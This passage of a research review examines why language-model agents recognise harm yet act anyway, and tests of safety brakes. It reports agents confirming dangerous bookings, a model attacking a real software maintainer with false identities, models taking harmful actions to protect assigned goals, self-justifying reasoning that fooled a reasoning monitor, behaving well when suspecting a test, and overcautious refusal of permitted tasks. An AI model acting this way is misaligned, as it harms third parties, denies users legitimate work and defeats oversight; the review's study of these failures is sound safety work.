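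The signal contained some information about whether the model could fix an error. Among wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while predictions from the model's stated confidence and other outputs were close to chance. The signal remained predictive after the researchers controlled for a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer, so it does not just measure question difficulty.

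To test whether the model uses the signal, the researchers replaced the input for each token of the answer with an average. This nearly eliminated the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure of this ability, d′, is 0 if the model accepts both equally often, and it fell from 1.17 to 0.09. The researchers then restored the original activity at one position in one layer at a time. Restoring it at the line break in layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, which recovered 74% of the loss. Restoring it at the last token of the answer in an earlier layer recovered all of the loss. Restoring it at two later positions recovered none, although probes could also read the signal there.

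Ablating the activity at the line break alone had no effect, but ablating it at the last token of the answer severely disrupted error detection in the early and middle layers. By layer 27, d′ had partly recovered to 0.82, but ablating both positions reduced it to 0.31. The two positions apparently carry the same signal, so ablating only the line break might have suggested that the model ignores the activity there. The main results also held in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

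This signal forms after the answer, so it can affect only what comes next, such as a verdict or a second attempt. The probe's high score is for predicting which errors the model will flag, and is not evidence that the model internally detected the 68% of errors it accepted.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found a similar connection when models judge a written solution. Copying activity from an invalid answer into GPT-oss-20B often reversed its verdict. In the early layers, this is much like replacing the text. But copying also reversed a fair share of verdicts in the later layers, where probes could detect whether the reasoning was valid, so the verdict seems to depend on that information.

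### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model can sometimes correct itself while writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering their activations at every token towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

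Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of its steered answers, and restarting improved 3.8% of all answers. Four smaller models improved less than 1% of their answers. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 runs.

The model seems to have detected the problem mostly from the text it had already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the off-topic beginning of an answer, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. Under continued steering, the model's own corrections improved the answer about twice as much as on-topic text of the same length that the researchers supplied, so the recent on-topic words explain only about half of why the model then stayed on topic.

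The researchers compared answers that matched their questions with answers that did not, and found 26 features of the model's activity that partly cause restarts. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce them. About half of the 26 were more active during off-topic text and the rest were less active, so they are not a simple signal that the text is off topic.

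Instructing the model to stop and get back on track if its answer drifted raised the restart rate to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. The instruction may simply have made phrases such as "wait" more likely. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts but no higher success rate.

Such resistance can make a direction look less influential in steering experiments than it is. It could also weaken a brake that relies on steering, because the model does not distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering.

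### The four requirements compared

| Study | Present | About the coming action | In time | Connected to the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Balogh and Jelasity) | The board, in most cases | Only if something applies the rules to the board | Probably not in the last layer | Little sign of it |
| Impossible questions (Du and Hu) | Yes | Yes, since no answer would be valid | Yes, before the answer | Yes when strengthened, but often too weak or misdirected |
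| Logical conclusions (Villuri and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, since it settles which verdict is right | Yes, before the verdict | Reaches the output, but a preference for "yes" outweighs it |
| Tool calls (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | A forecast of the choice, not of its result | Yes, but not about success or harm | Yes, before the reasoning | Yes under continued steering |
| Grid of cells (Okcu and colleagues) | Facts about the surroundings | Partly | Unclear, since the reports came from separate runs | Not shown by the edits to activity |
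| Trivia answers (Kumaran and colleagues) | Yes | No, about the answer already given | Too late for the answer, in time for the verdict | Yes, to the verdict |
| Off-topic answers (McKenzie and colleagues) | In a small share of answers | No, about text already written | Too late for the first words, in time for the rest | Yes, in part |

The trivia and off-topic experiments provide the best evidence that a signal naturally influences behaviour, but their signals evaluate text that the model has already produced. Du and Hu come closest to finding an early warning that meets all four requirements, but they mostly tested it by adding an artificial signal or subtracting a large one. A stricter test would take impossible questions that a model objects to, remove only the natural warning, and check whether the model then answers.

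## Agents that recognise harm and act anyway

Most experiments on internal activity examine a single answer. An agent reads many pages and takes many steps before it acts, so researchers usually change what it reads and record what it does.

### The spa booking as a controlled experiment

The hot tub booking for a pregnant client is one of 600 scenarios that Zhou and colleagues built from 150 rules. Each rule combines a fact about a person (the client's pregnancy), a fact about an item (the tub's temperature) and something that connects them (the booking). The agent's only instruction is to take care of a request in the user's inbox. It has to read the email, follow a link to the spa's website, look at the session, fill in the form, confirm and reply, which takes at least 10 to 12 steps. The website also offers a safe alternative. A run counts as harmful if the website's log shows that the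 agent confirmed the dangerous session for the client, so nobody has to interpret what the agent wrote.

No page contains both facts. To check that no single page revealed the danger, the researchers showed pages to a model and asked whether it was safe to go ahead. The model told dangerous bookings from safe ones almost perfectly when it saw all the pages and could reason first, but could not tell them apart when it saw only one page. When it had to choose between proceeding and stopping, with no option to call the case unclear, it became somewhat more cautious about items that are dangerous for some people, such as a card with a small battery. Two people who read a sample of the tasks would have carried out none of the dangerous requests as written and almost all of the safe ones.

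Every scenario has a safe version. In the spa example, only the water temperature changes, from 40 °C to 32 °C. Three more versions keep the dangerous pages and add one sentence that states the hazard. The first puts it in the user's instruction, the second in the email from the colleague who wants the booking, and the third in the user's instruction as a quotation from that colleague.

Zhou and colleagues tested general-purpose models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families. The models carried out the harm in 70.9 to 91.6% of runs when they acted without reasoning first, compared with 17.5 to 51.9% with reasoning. They completed 91.8 to 99.6% of the matching safe tasks, so they could do the tasks and did not refuse indiscriminately. When the user's instruction stated the hazard, harmful runs fell to between 1.1 and 22.0%. For Qwen3.8-Max without reasoning, the rate fell from 91.6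 to 10.9%. The models evidently contained the information that a hot tub can be dangerous in pregnancy, but they often failed to apply it when the relevant facts were on different pages.

Harm was more common when the facts were harder to combine. Without reasoning, the average harm rate was 63% on tasks where the agent only had to match an item or a person to a list, and 89% on tasks where it had to work out which version of a booking was in force or what a pending change would do. Two agents trained specifically to operate computers improved little or not at all when the user stated the hazard. OpenCUA-32B carried out the harm in 82.2% of runs without the warning and 71.6% with it, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B did not improve. Difficulty in combining pages can't explain the failures after the warning, because a single sentence contained everything the agents needed.

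### Did the agents know?

The agents had opened the decisive page before acting in at least 99.3% of runs. Zhou and colleagues also showed the same models the pages from each task and asked what the record contained about the person and whether the booking should go ahead. The models reported the record correctly in 84 to 95% of tasks.

With reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90 to 97% of the dangerous tasks and only 9 to 15% of the safe ones. When they acted on the same pages, they carried out 18 to 51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" to more than four fifths of those. Without reasoning, they judged the tasks poorly, answering "stop" for 62 to 73% of the dangerous ones and 38 to 44% of the safe ones. Much of the harm they did without reasoning may therefore come from a missing or unreliable warning, and only the models that reasoned show a clear knowing–doing gap.

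The verdicts came from separate runs, so the agents may never have reached them while working. Their written reasoning is better evidence of what they recognised at the time. In one run, the agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this a potential safety issue and confirmed the scan. Two other language models read the harmful runs and found similar statements in 81 to 87% of those from one DeepSeek model, 62% of Qwen3.8-Max's and 50% of GLM-5.3-Flash's. The agents usually then told the user that the task was done, without mentioning the danger.

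However, these figures are harder to interpret because the software did not show the agent its earlier reasoning. At each step, the agent received its earlier replies and actions and the two previous screenshots. An agent that worked out the conflict while looking at the booking form could therefore reach the final page without any record of that conflict. In such a run, the agent would have recognised the harm, but the warning would be missing at the commitment point rather than present but too weak.

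A test at the final click supports this explanation for some of the failures. Zhou and colleagues replayed runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the page where the next click would confirm the booking. They let the agent continue in one copy of each run, and in the other they first asked it whether the action on the page should go ahead as it stood. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. It reduced safe confirmations by less than 3 points.

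The effect depended on where the agent had read the fact about the person. When the fact was in the website's record, which was still in view, the agent answered "stop" in 29 to 45% of dangerous tasks, and harm fell by 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read it several pages earlier in an email, it answered "stop" in only 2 to 14%. With all the pages in front of it and time to reason, the same model had answered "stop" at least 90% of the time. The question helped mainly when the information needed to answer it was still in view. An agent that carried the client's record forward to the last page might confirm fewer dangerous bookings, but the experiment did not test this.

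### The same warning in different places

The versions with an added sentence show how much the location of a warning matters. These are the shares of runs in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash carried out the harm:

| Where the agent could find the hazard | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Only by combining pages | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| In the colleague's email | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| In the user's instruction, as a quotation from the colleague | 14.4% | 1.9% |
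| In the user's instruction, in the user's own words | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The warning's effect depended heavily on whether it appeared in the instruction or on the screen, and little on whether it came from the user or the colleague. Developers often train models to give more weight to the user's instructions than to text the models come across, partly to protect them against commands hidden in web pages. This training may make agents slow to act on a true warning in an email. Memory may again explain part of the difference, because the agent sees the instruction at every step, whereas the email drops out of view.

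Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents neglect safety in particular by replacing the safety limits in 47 rules about physical limits with budgets or entitlements. For example, a traveller who had to stay below 2,500 m became one whose tours could cost no more than £250. When the new limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with reasoning, compared with 82.3% and 52.6% for the original safety limits. Facts on the screen seem to have little influence on the agent's actions in general, though safety facts have somewhat more than others. The comparison is imperfect because the agent also broke many budget limits that the user had stated, possibly because it treated them as negotiable.

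A general reminder reduced harm less than a specific warning. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent) included a reminder to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting, the harm rate fell by about 22 percentage points, both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it was still 28.3%, compared with about 2% when the user named the hazard.

### Avoiding harm by leaving work undone

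Models from Anthropic and OpenAI rarely took the harmful action. When the agent had to combine the pages itself, none of the five configurations that Zhou and colleagues tested did so in more than 3.6% of runs. When these agents stopped, they named the risk, but they also failed to complete many safe bookings. Claude Opus 5.5 took no harmful actions in these runs and completed 78.4% of the matched safe tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 65.5% of them without reasoning and 41.8% with it. GPT-6.1-sol did best at its lowest reasoning effort, taking the harmful action in 3.6% of runs and completing 83.6% of the safe tasks.

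At high effort, GPT-6.1-sol did harm in only 0.2% of runs, but it completed only 24.2% of the matching safe tasks. In 93% of the dangerous runs, it looped until it reached the 40-step limit. Judged by harm rate alone, it would seem to have an excellent brake. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, deliberately stopped on 23.8 to 32.5% of the safe tasks. Either its warnings respond to things other than the danger, or it stops on weak warnings. The researchers could not examine the internals of these models to find out which.

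### Tasks in which researchers can calculate the right action

Whether an assistant should confirm a booking is partly a matter of judgment. In some other tasks, a formula gives the best action. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had the language model Gemma 2 press one of several buttons, each of which paid a random reward with its own average. A good player has to balance pressing the button that has paid best so far against trying others that may be better. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method does this by giving each button a score. In its standard form the score is

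average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how often the player has pressed this button. Suppose that after 20 presses, one button has paid 0.5 on average over ten presses and another has paid 0.2 over two. Their scores are about 1.27 and 1.93, so the method picks the second, about which the player knows less. A button that the player has never pressed comes first.

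The researchers told the largest version of Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of cases, but when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these correct cases, it pressed the best button it had already tried, although the method called for a new one. This is stronger evidence of a knowing–doing gap than a judgement from a separate run, because the model had just written the calculation and could still read it when it chose.

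Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the two smaller versions of the model, rewarding them when they reasoned and then made a high-scoring choice. After training, the share of buttons the smallest version tried rose by 12 percentage points. It also copied the most common action in its history less often, with the rate falling from 70% to 35% when that history contained few repetitions. The researchers conclude that the training narrowed the knowing–doing gap, but the figures of 87% and 21% come from the largest version, which they did not train this way.

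Making the agent try every button once at the start was simpler and more effective. The largest version then performed almost as well as the UCB method. Its main weakness therefore seems to have been that it avoided untried buttons, even when its own calculation favoured them.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, put a price on the gap. Their agents managed stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as a blocked port or a surge in demand, affected costs, and the agents had to infer them from noisy weekly reports. Before each order, the agent wrote down what it believed was happening. Deb and Krishnan compared each agent's total cost with those of two computer programs. One used a fixed ordering rule and ignored the warning signs. The other saw the same reports as the agent and used probability theory to estimate the hidden conditions. The skill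 score is

(cost of the fixed rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the fixed rule − cost of the estimating program)

In one episode, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the estimating program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The estimating program's use of the warning signs saved $2,169 compared with the fixed rule. Claude saved $562, so its score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

All four models named 84 to 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their average scores differed widely. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. The last two would have scored higher on average by following the fixed rule.

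The models made opposite mistakes. During a long port blockage, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped ordering by sea because 104 units were already on their way, even though it had noted that the port was congested. It ran out of stock for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates, flying in goods and ordering far more than it could sell, and the costs continued after the canal reopened. A brake that reacted more strongly to every warning would not have helped, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed to react less.

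Deb and Krishnan attribute the differences to how the agents act, not what they know, but diagnosing a problem correctly is not the same as predicting its outcome. An agent may know that the port is blocked and still misjudge when its goods will arrive, as Claude Sonnet 5 apparently did. The estimating program also had the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents had only a description in words. Another of their measures is even harder to interpret. Weeks in which an agent correctly named a problem ended in a shortage 24 to 34% of the time, compared with only 11 to 19% for weeks in which it missed one. This is probably because the worst problems were both the easiest to notice and the hardest to overcome, and surely not because naming a problem caused shortages.

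### When reasoning closes the gap

Reasoning reduced harm in the spa experiment but did not eliminate it. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a case where reasoning nearly closed the gap between judgement and action, though they tested tool use, not harm. They asked 18 models which tools a task required and separately recorded which tools the models used. They measured the gap as the share of tasks where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly.

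In tasks that always required tools, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly 43.87% of the time, and judged wrongly but acted correctly 1.29% of the time. For the reasoning version, these shares were 4.31% and 2.35%. The reasoning version was much more likely to make a tool call it had judged necessary.

Reasoning did not help in the same way when the right choice was not to use a tool. In tasks that required no tools, Qwen3-235B judged correctly but called one anyway in 1.76% of cases without reasoning and 19.85% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 23.12% to 41.96%. An unnecessary call does little damage, but the pattern matters because a brake has to hold an action back. In mixed tasks, where only some steps required a tool, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a gap of only −9.16 points, but it was wrong in both judgment and action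 on 80% of these tasks, so a small gap can also mean that a model rarely judges or acts correctly.

### A stated choice that almost fixes the action

What a model says it will do is sometimes closely connected to what it then does. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave 252 dilemmas to Qwen2.5-32B. In each, the model could either do something harmful to protect its assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. It first stated its choice in a single token and then acted by calling a tool. In some runs, the researchers inserted the choice themselves so they could also see what the model did after choices it would hardly ever make on its own.

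After an inserted harmful choice, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time. After an inserted refusal, it did so about 3% of the time. If q₁ and q₀ are these two rates and w is the probability that the model chooses harm, the overall probability of a harmful action is

q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) w ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 w

If the model chooses harm in half of all cases, it acts harmfully in about 51%. Because the researchers set the choice, the experiment shows that the choice caused the action.

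This result can be reconciled with the runs in which agents wrote down a danger and confirmed anyway. The inserted token was a decision, and the action followed at once, while the decision was still in the text. A remark that a booking may be unsafe falls short of a decision to cancel it, and the agent may no longer have the remark when it reaches the last page. Jaipersaud and Creager also limit their result to this simple procedure with one model.

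They found weaker connections when they made the situations more realistic. In a short story that spelled out the facts, the model chose harm in 47.8% of its answers when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to act through a tool call. A test that only asks a model what it would do could therefore underestimate how often it acts harmfully. In a simulated mailbox, the model took harmful actions in 45.3% of runs when it was given all the facts, including which action would save its goal, but in 2.8% when it had to find everything out for itself. In the hardest version, 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, so the drop was mostly not due to restraint.

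### Incidents with real targets

Researchers built the settings for all of these experiments, but in July 2026 agents acted against real people during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

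The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In some runs, errors in the task description also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, although it behaved similarly in some runs without this problem. The incident shows that such actions are possible outside a simulation, but not how common they would be in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether the model took its targets for real people, as AISI initially found mixed evidence.

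AISI published a follow-up analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues), in October 2026. The researchers used a simulation to restart the most serious run from just before the attack. During long tasks, software replaces the model's earlier history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

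With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped when the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, but it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. As in the spa experiment, the model responded more to an instruction than to facts about who would suffer. The facts were in the summary when the model acted, so it can't have lost them, whereas the booking agents may have.

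Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question, since only three models showed a clear mismatch between answer and action when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The researchers also asked the questions in separate runs, so the models may not have made this judgment while attacking.

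The models' written reasoning suggests that they often did not consider harm. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have thought about harm, or may not have written the thought down. When the models did consider harm, they often added that the targets were simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the rest in 8% or less. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. Only the second kind of restraint could be the brake this report discusses, and Mythos 5 might attack more often if the obstacles were smaller. The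 newer Anthropic models attacked in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or behaved well because they recognised the test.

### What the written reasoning can show

If a model wrongly believes that its surroundings are simulated, it has no reason to expect real harm, so its outcome prediction is wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic initially gave this explanation for three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September after a closer investigation, which also covered a fourth incident in less depth. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that it should not have inferred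 the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history, and they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When the researchers edited the history to make it more obvious that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's stated belief therefore seems to have been partly a justification for continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar bias in the case they studied, where every clearly invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

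In one of the other two incidents that Anthropic examined closely, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added signs that the attack was not allowed, the model attacked much less often, so information about permission did influence its actions. In the other incident, an unreleased research model first concluded that it was in a copy of the internet and stopped as soon as it realised that this was wrong. But it continued in most reruns, so the stop in the original run may have been luck.

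Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested an automated system that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that the system would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Systems that check actions as they happen did better.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that their booking agents' written reasoning may not reflect what drives their actions. When an agent writes that a scan is dangerous and then confirms it, the sentence may express a judgment that something else outweighed, or it may have had no influence on the choice. Researchers could distinguish the two by removing or rewriting the sentence just before the final click, as Jaipersaud and Creager did with their inserted choices, and checking whether the agent still confirms.

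## Attempts to build a working brake

Developers can try to stop an agent's mistakes before anyone knows why its own warnings have so little effect. Adding the word "Wait" to the text makes many models correct errors they would otherwise leave, and a one-sentence safety reminder made Zhou and colleagues' booking agents somewhat less harmful. More ambitious brakes add a second model that predicts trouble, train the agent to check itself, or build the agent around an explicit forward model.

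### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that 100 of an agent's 1,000 runs would fail. A critic, a second model that predicts when the agent will fail, flags 90 of these runs and 90 of the 900 that would succeed. The system intervenes in each flagged run, for example by undoing the last action. If this prevents 30% of the flagged failures, 27 more runs succeed. If it ruins 40% of the flagged successes, 36 more runs fail. The agent now fails 109 times instead of 100, even though the critic catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 10% of successes.

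Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write this balance as

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Here p is the share of runs that fail without the critic, r is the share of those failures that stepping in saves, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. In the example, p is 10%, r is 27% and d is 4%, so the success rate falls by 0.9 percentage points. Stepping in helps only if

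p > d / (r + d)

which is 12.9% in this case. If 200 of the 1,000 runs would fail, the same critic would save 54 runs and ruin 32. Halving the false alarms would also be enough, because the critic would then save 27 runs and ruin 18.

The formula counts all failures equally, which suits ordinary tasks better than dangerous ones. If each ruined success leaves a client to make her own booking, and each saved failure spares a client an injury, then ruining 36 successes to save 27 failures may be a good trade.

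Vasudev and colleagues found that an accurate critic can do a lot of damage in practice. They trained a small model as the critic, using 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and GAIA, a set of tasks that also require tools. On new tasks, the critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

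On HotPotQA, the best version of this brake left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at 70.3% and lowered Qwen-3-8B's from 57.0% to 54.7%. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. On GAIA, which had only 30 tasks, MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 30 points. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than one with 0.6 billion.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. After the system undid one action, the agent often gave up a correct answer and started searching needlessly, which set off more interventions. The critic's timing was also hardly better than chance. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 51% of HotPotQA questions with the critic and on 49% when the system intervened equally often at random.

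One likely reason is that the critic learned from the outcome of whole attempts. Its warning means the task is going badly, not that the last action was a mistake, so undoing that action may leave the real problem in place. Better predictions would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that stepping in only on attempts that would otherwise fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points. Making two full attempts and always picking the better one would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. But an agent that sends emails or confirms bookings can't make two real attempts and keep only one.

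They recommend first trying a critic on about 50 tasks, with and without interventions, to estimate p, r and d. In their trial with Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent failed 89% of the tasks (p). Intervening turned about 12% of failures into successes (r) and about 56% of successes into failures (d). The formula predicted a small gain because the failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%. In the full test, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

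Comparing the agent's success rates with and without the critic would lead to the same decision as the formula, because p exceeds the threshold exactly when the agent succeeds more often with the critic. The formula's separate rates do show where the losses come from, but they can be imprecise. If an agent succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks, for example, each trial yields only five or six successes from which to estimate d.

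### Forecasting what a step will lead to

A critic that outputs only a probability gives the agent no information about what to change. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a critic that describes the expected consequences in words. In their example, an agent trying to get a Python project running might change the computer's main Python version, which fixes the project but breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

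Before SafePred starts, a language model turns written safety policies into a list of rules. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and a second language model predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task later. This model then lists any rules that the predicted outcome would break. If the risk is too high, SafePred sends the agent an explanation, and the agent has to revise its plan and propose another action. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

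The tests used an agent based on GPT-4o and a predictor based on Qwen3-Max. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 87% to 99%, and task completion rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden commands from an attacker, rule-following rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. A rival system that checks actions against rules without predicting their consequences reached 93% rule-following and 24% completion on OS-Harm, and 92.9% and 76.2% on WASP.

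Unlike the critic of Vasudev and colleagues, SafePred made the agent both safer and more successful. It intervenes before the action takes effect and gives the agent a description of the problem. There was also more room for improvement on OS-Harm, where the unprotected agent failed 78% of the tasks.

There is much less evidence that forecasting delayed consequences matters. Chen and colleagues designed SafePred to handle delayed risks, and the percentages they report imply that 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved such risks. The agent broke a rule in three of those tasks without protection, in three with the rival system, and in none with SafePred.

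The quality of the predictor also matters. With smaller Qwen3 models as the predictor, the agent followed the rules in 92 to 93% of runs but completed only 19 to 23% of tasks, about as many as without protection. Chen and colleagues explain that weaker models often misclassify reasonable exploration as dangerous. Even the strong predictor wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps in recorded WASP runs. If such errors were independent, a run of 12 safe steps would have a 42% chance of at least one false alarm. After each false alarm, the agent has to propose a new action, but it may still complete the task.

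### Rewriting a thought before the action

Many agents write a short thought before each action, so a brake can also act on the thought. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), researchers halted an agent whenever its stated thought was dangerous, which almost eliminated unsafe behaviour but also ended the task. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues instead use a small language model, Thought-Aligner, to rewrite risky thoughts. Thought-Aligner reads the user's instruction, the earlier thoughts and observations, and the new thought. If it rewrites the new thought, the agent chooses its action based on the rewritten version.

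Jiang and colleagues trained Thought-Aligner in two stages. It first learned to copy about 33,000 safe thoughts, so that it would not interfere needlessly. It then learned to turn about 41,000 unsafe thoughts into safe ones with as few changes as possible. The 7-billion-parameter version takes about a tenth of a second per step.

Tests of Thought-Aligner used six models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 cases in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. The share of safe runs was 43 to 69% without protection, depending on the model, and 92 to 98% with Thought-Aligner. The share of helpful runs rose for five of the models but fell from 24.3% to 18.8% for GPT-4.1, and stayed below 45% for all six.

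Jiang and colleagues also asked each agent to review its own thought before acting. This raised the share of safe runs by about 8 to 31 percentage points, compared with 29 to 52 points for Thought-Aligner. The agents could therefore recognise some of the danger themselves, at least when asked. The rest of Thought-Aligner's improvement may have come from knowledge it added, or from wording that guided the action more firmly. In either case, text written just before an action can largely control it, as Jaipersaud and Creager also found when they inserted choices.

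### Needless refusal

A brake can score well on safety by stopping everything that looks dangerous. To detect this, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, took harmful tasks and wrote four versions of each: an openly harmful one, a forbidden one that looks routine, a permitted one that looks risky, and an ordinary permitted one. All four use the same tools and similar steps, so an agent that can do one should be able to do the others.

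GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4%. Lack of skill probably explains little of the low completion rates, because Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, while a version with its restraints removed completed 90.2%. That version behaved safely in only 66.4% of the forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4% for the original.

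Yang and colleagues also tested the released Thought-Aligner and trained a larger rewriter of the same kind. Its training examples included needless refusals, which it had to turn into thoughts that resumed the work. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of risky-looking permitted tasks the agent completed, and the second is the percentage of routine-looking forbidden tasks in which it behaved safely.

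| Agent | No rewriting | Released Thought-Aligner | Rewriter trained on both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 32.6 / 99.7 | 57.8 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 51.6 / 95.2 | 58.9 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 55.6 / 97.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 38.5 / 83.5 | 37.3 / 88.7 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

Across ten agents, the new rewriter raised completion of the permitted tasks by 18.2 points on average and safety on the forbidden ones by 5.4 points. Since both improved, the rewriter must be responding to more than how alarming a task looks. In one case, an agent without it refused a permitted publication task but went along with a routine-looking request that led to publicly harassing someone. With the rewriter, the agent completed the permitted task and stopped the harmful one.

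Along with this improvement, GPT-5.5's safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Its score on the routine-looking forbidden tasks did not change, so the loss must have come from the other versions. Language models also did the scoring, on a scale from 0 to 3. Human helpfulness scores were within one point of theirs in 91% of comparisons, but a one-point difference can decide whether a run passes.

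### Training a model to check its own answers

Training can try to strengthen the agent's own brake, whereas a separate predictor leaves the agent unchanged. In Schmied and colleagues' button game, reinforcement learning on the choice of action narrowed the knowing–doing gap. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, Chen and colleagues trained models only on judging, then tested whether this changed how they solved problems.

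In each round of training, a model answered mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers against the correct ones. The researchers then showed the model some of its own answers, half of them right and half wrong, and rewarded it only for telling which were which, never for solving a problem. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models in the usual way, with rewards only for right answers.

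Training on judging worked about as well as training on solving. Across six sets of problems, the largest model (7 billion parameters) averaged 38.4% after training on judging and 38.9% after training on solving. The smallest (1.5 billion) averaged 21.7% after training on judging and 20.2% after training on solving. The models trained on judging also wrote less, and the largest used about a quarter as much text per problem.

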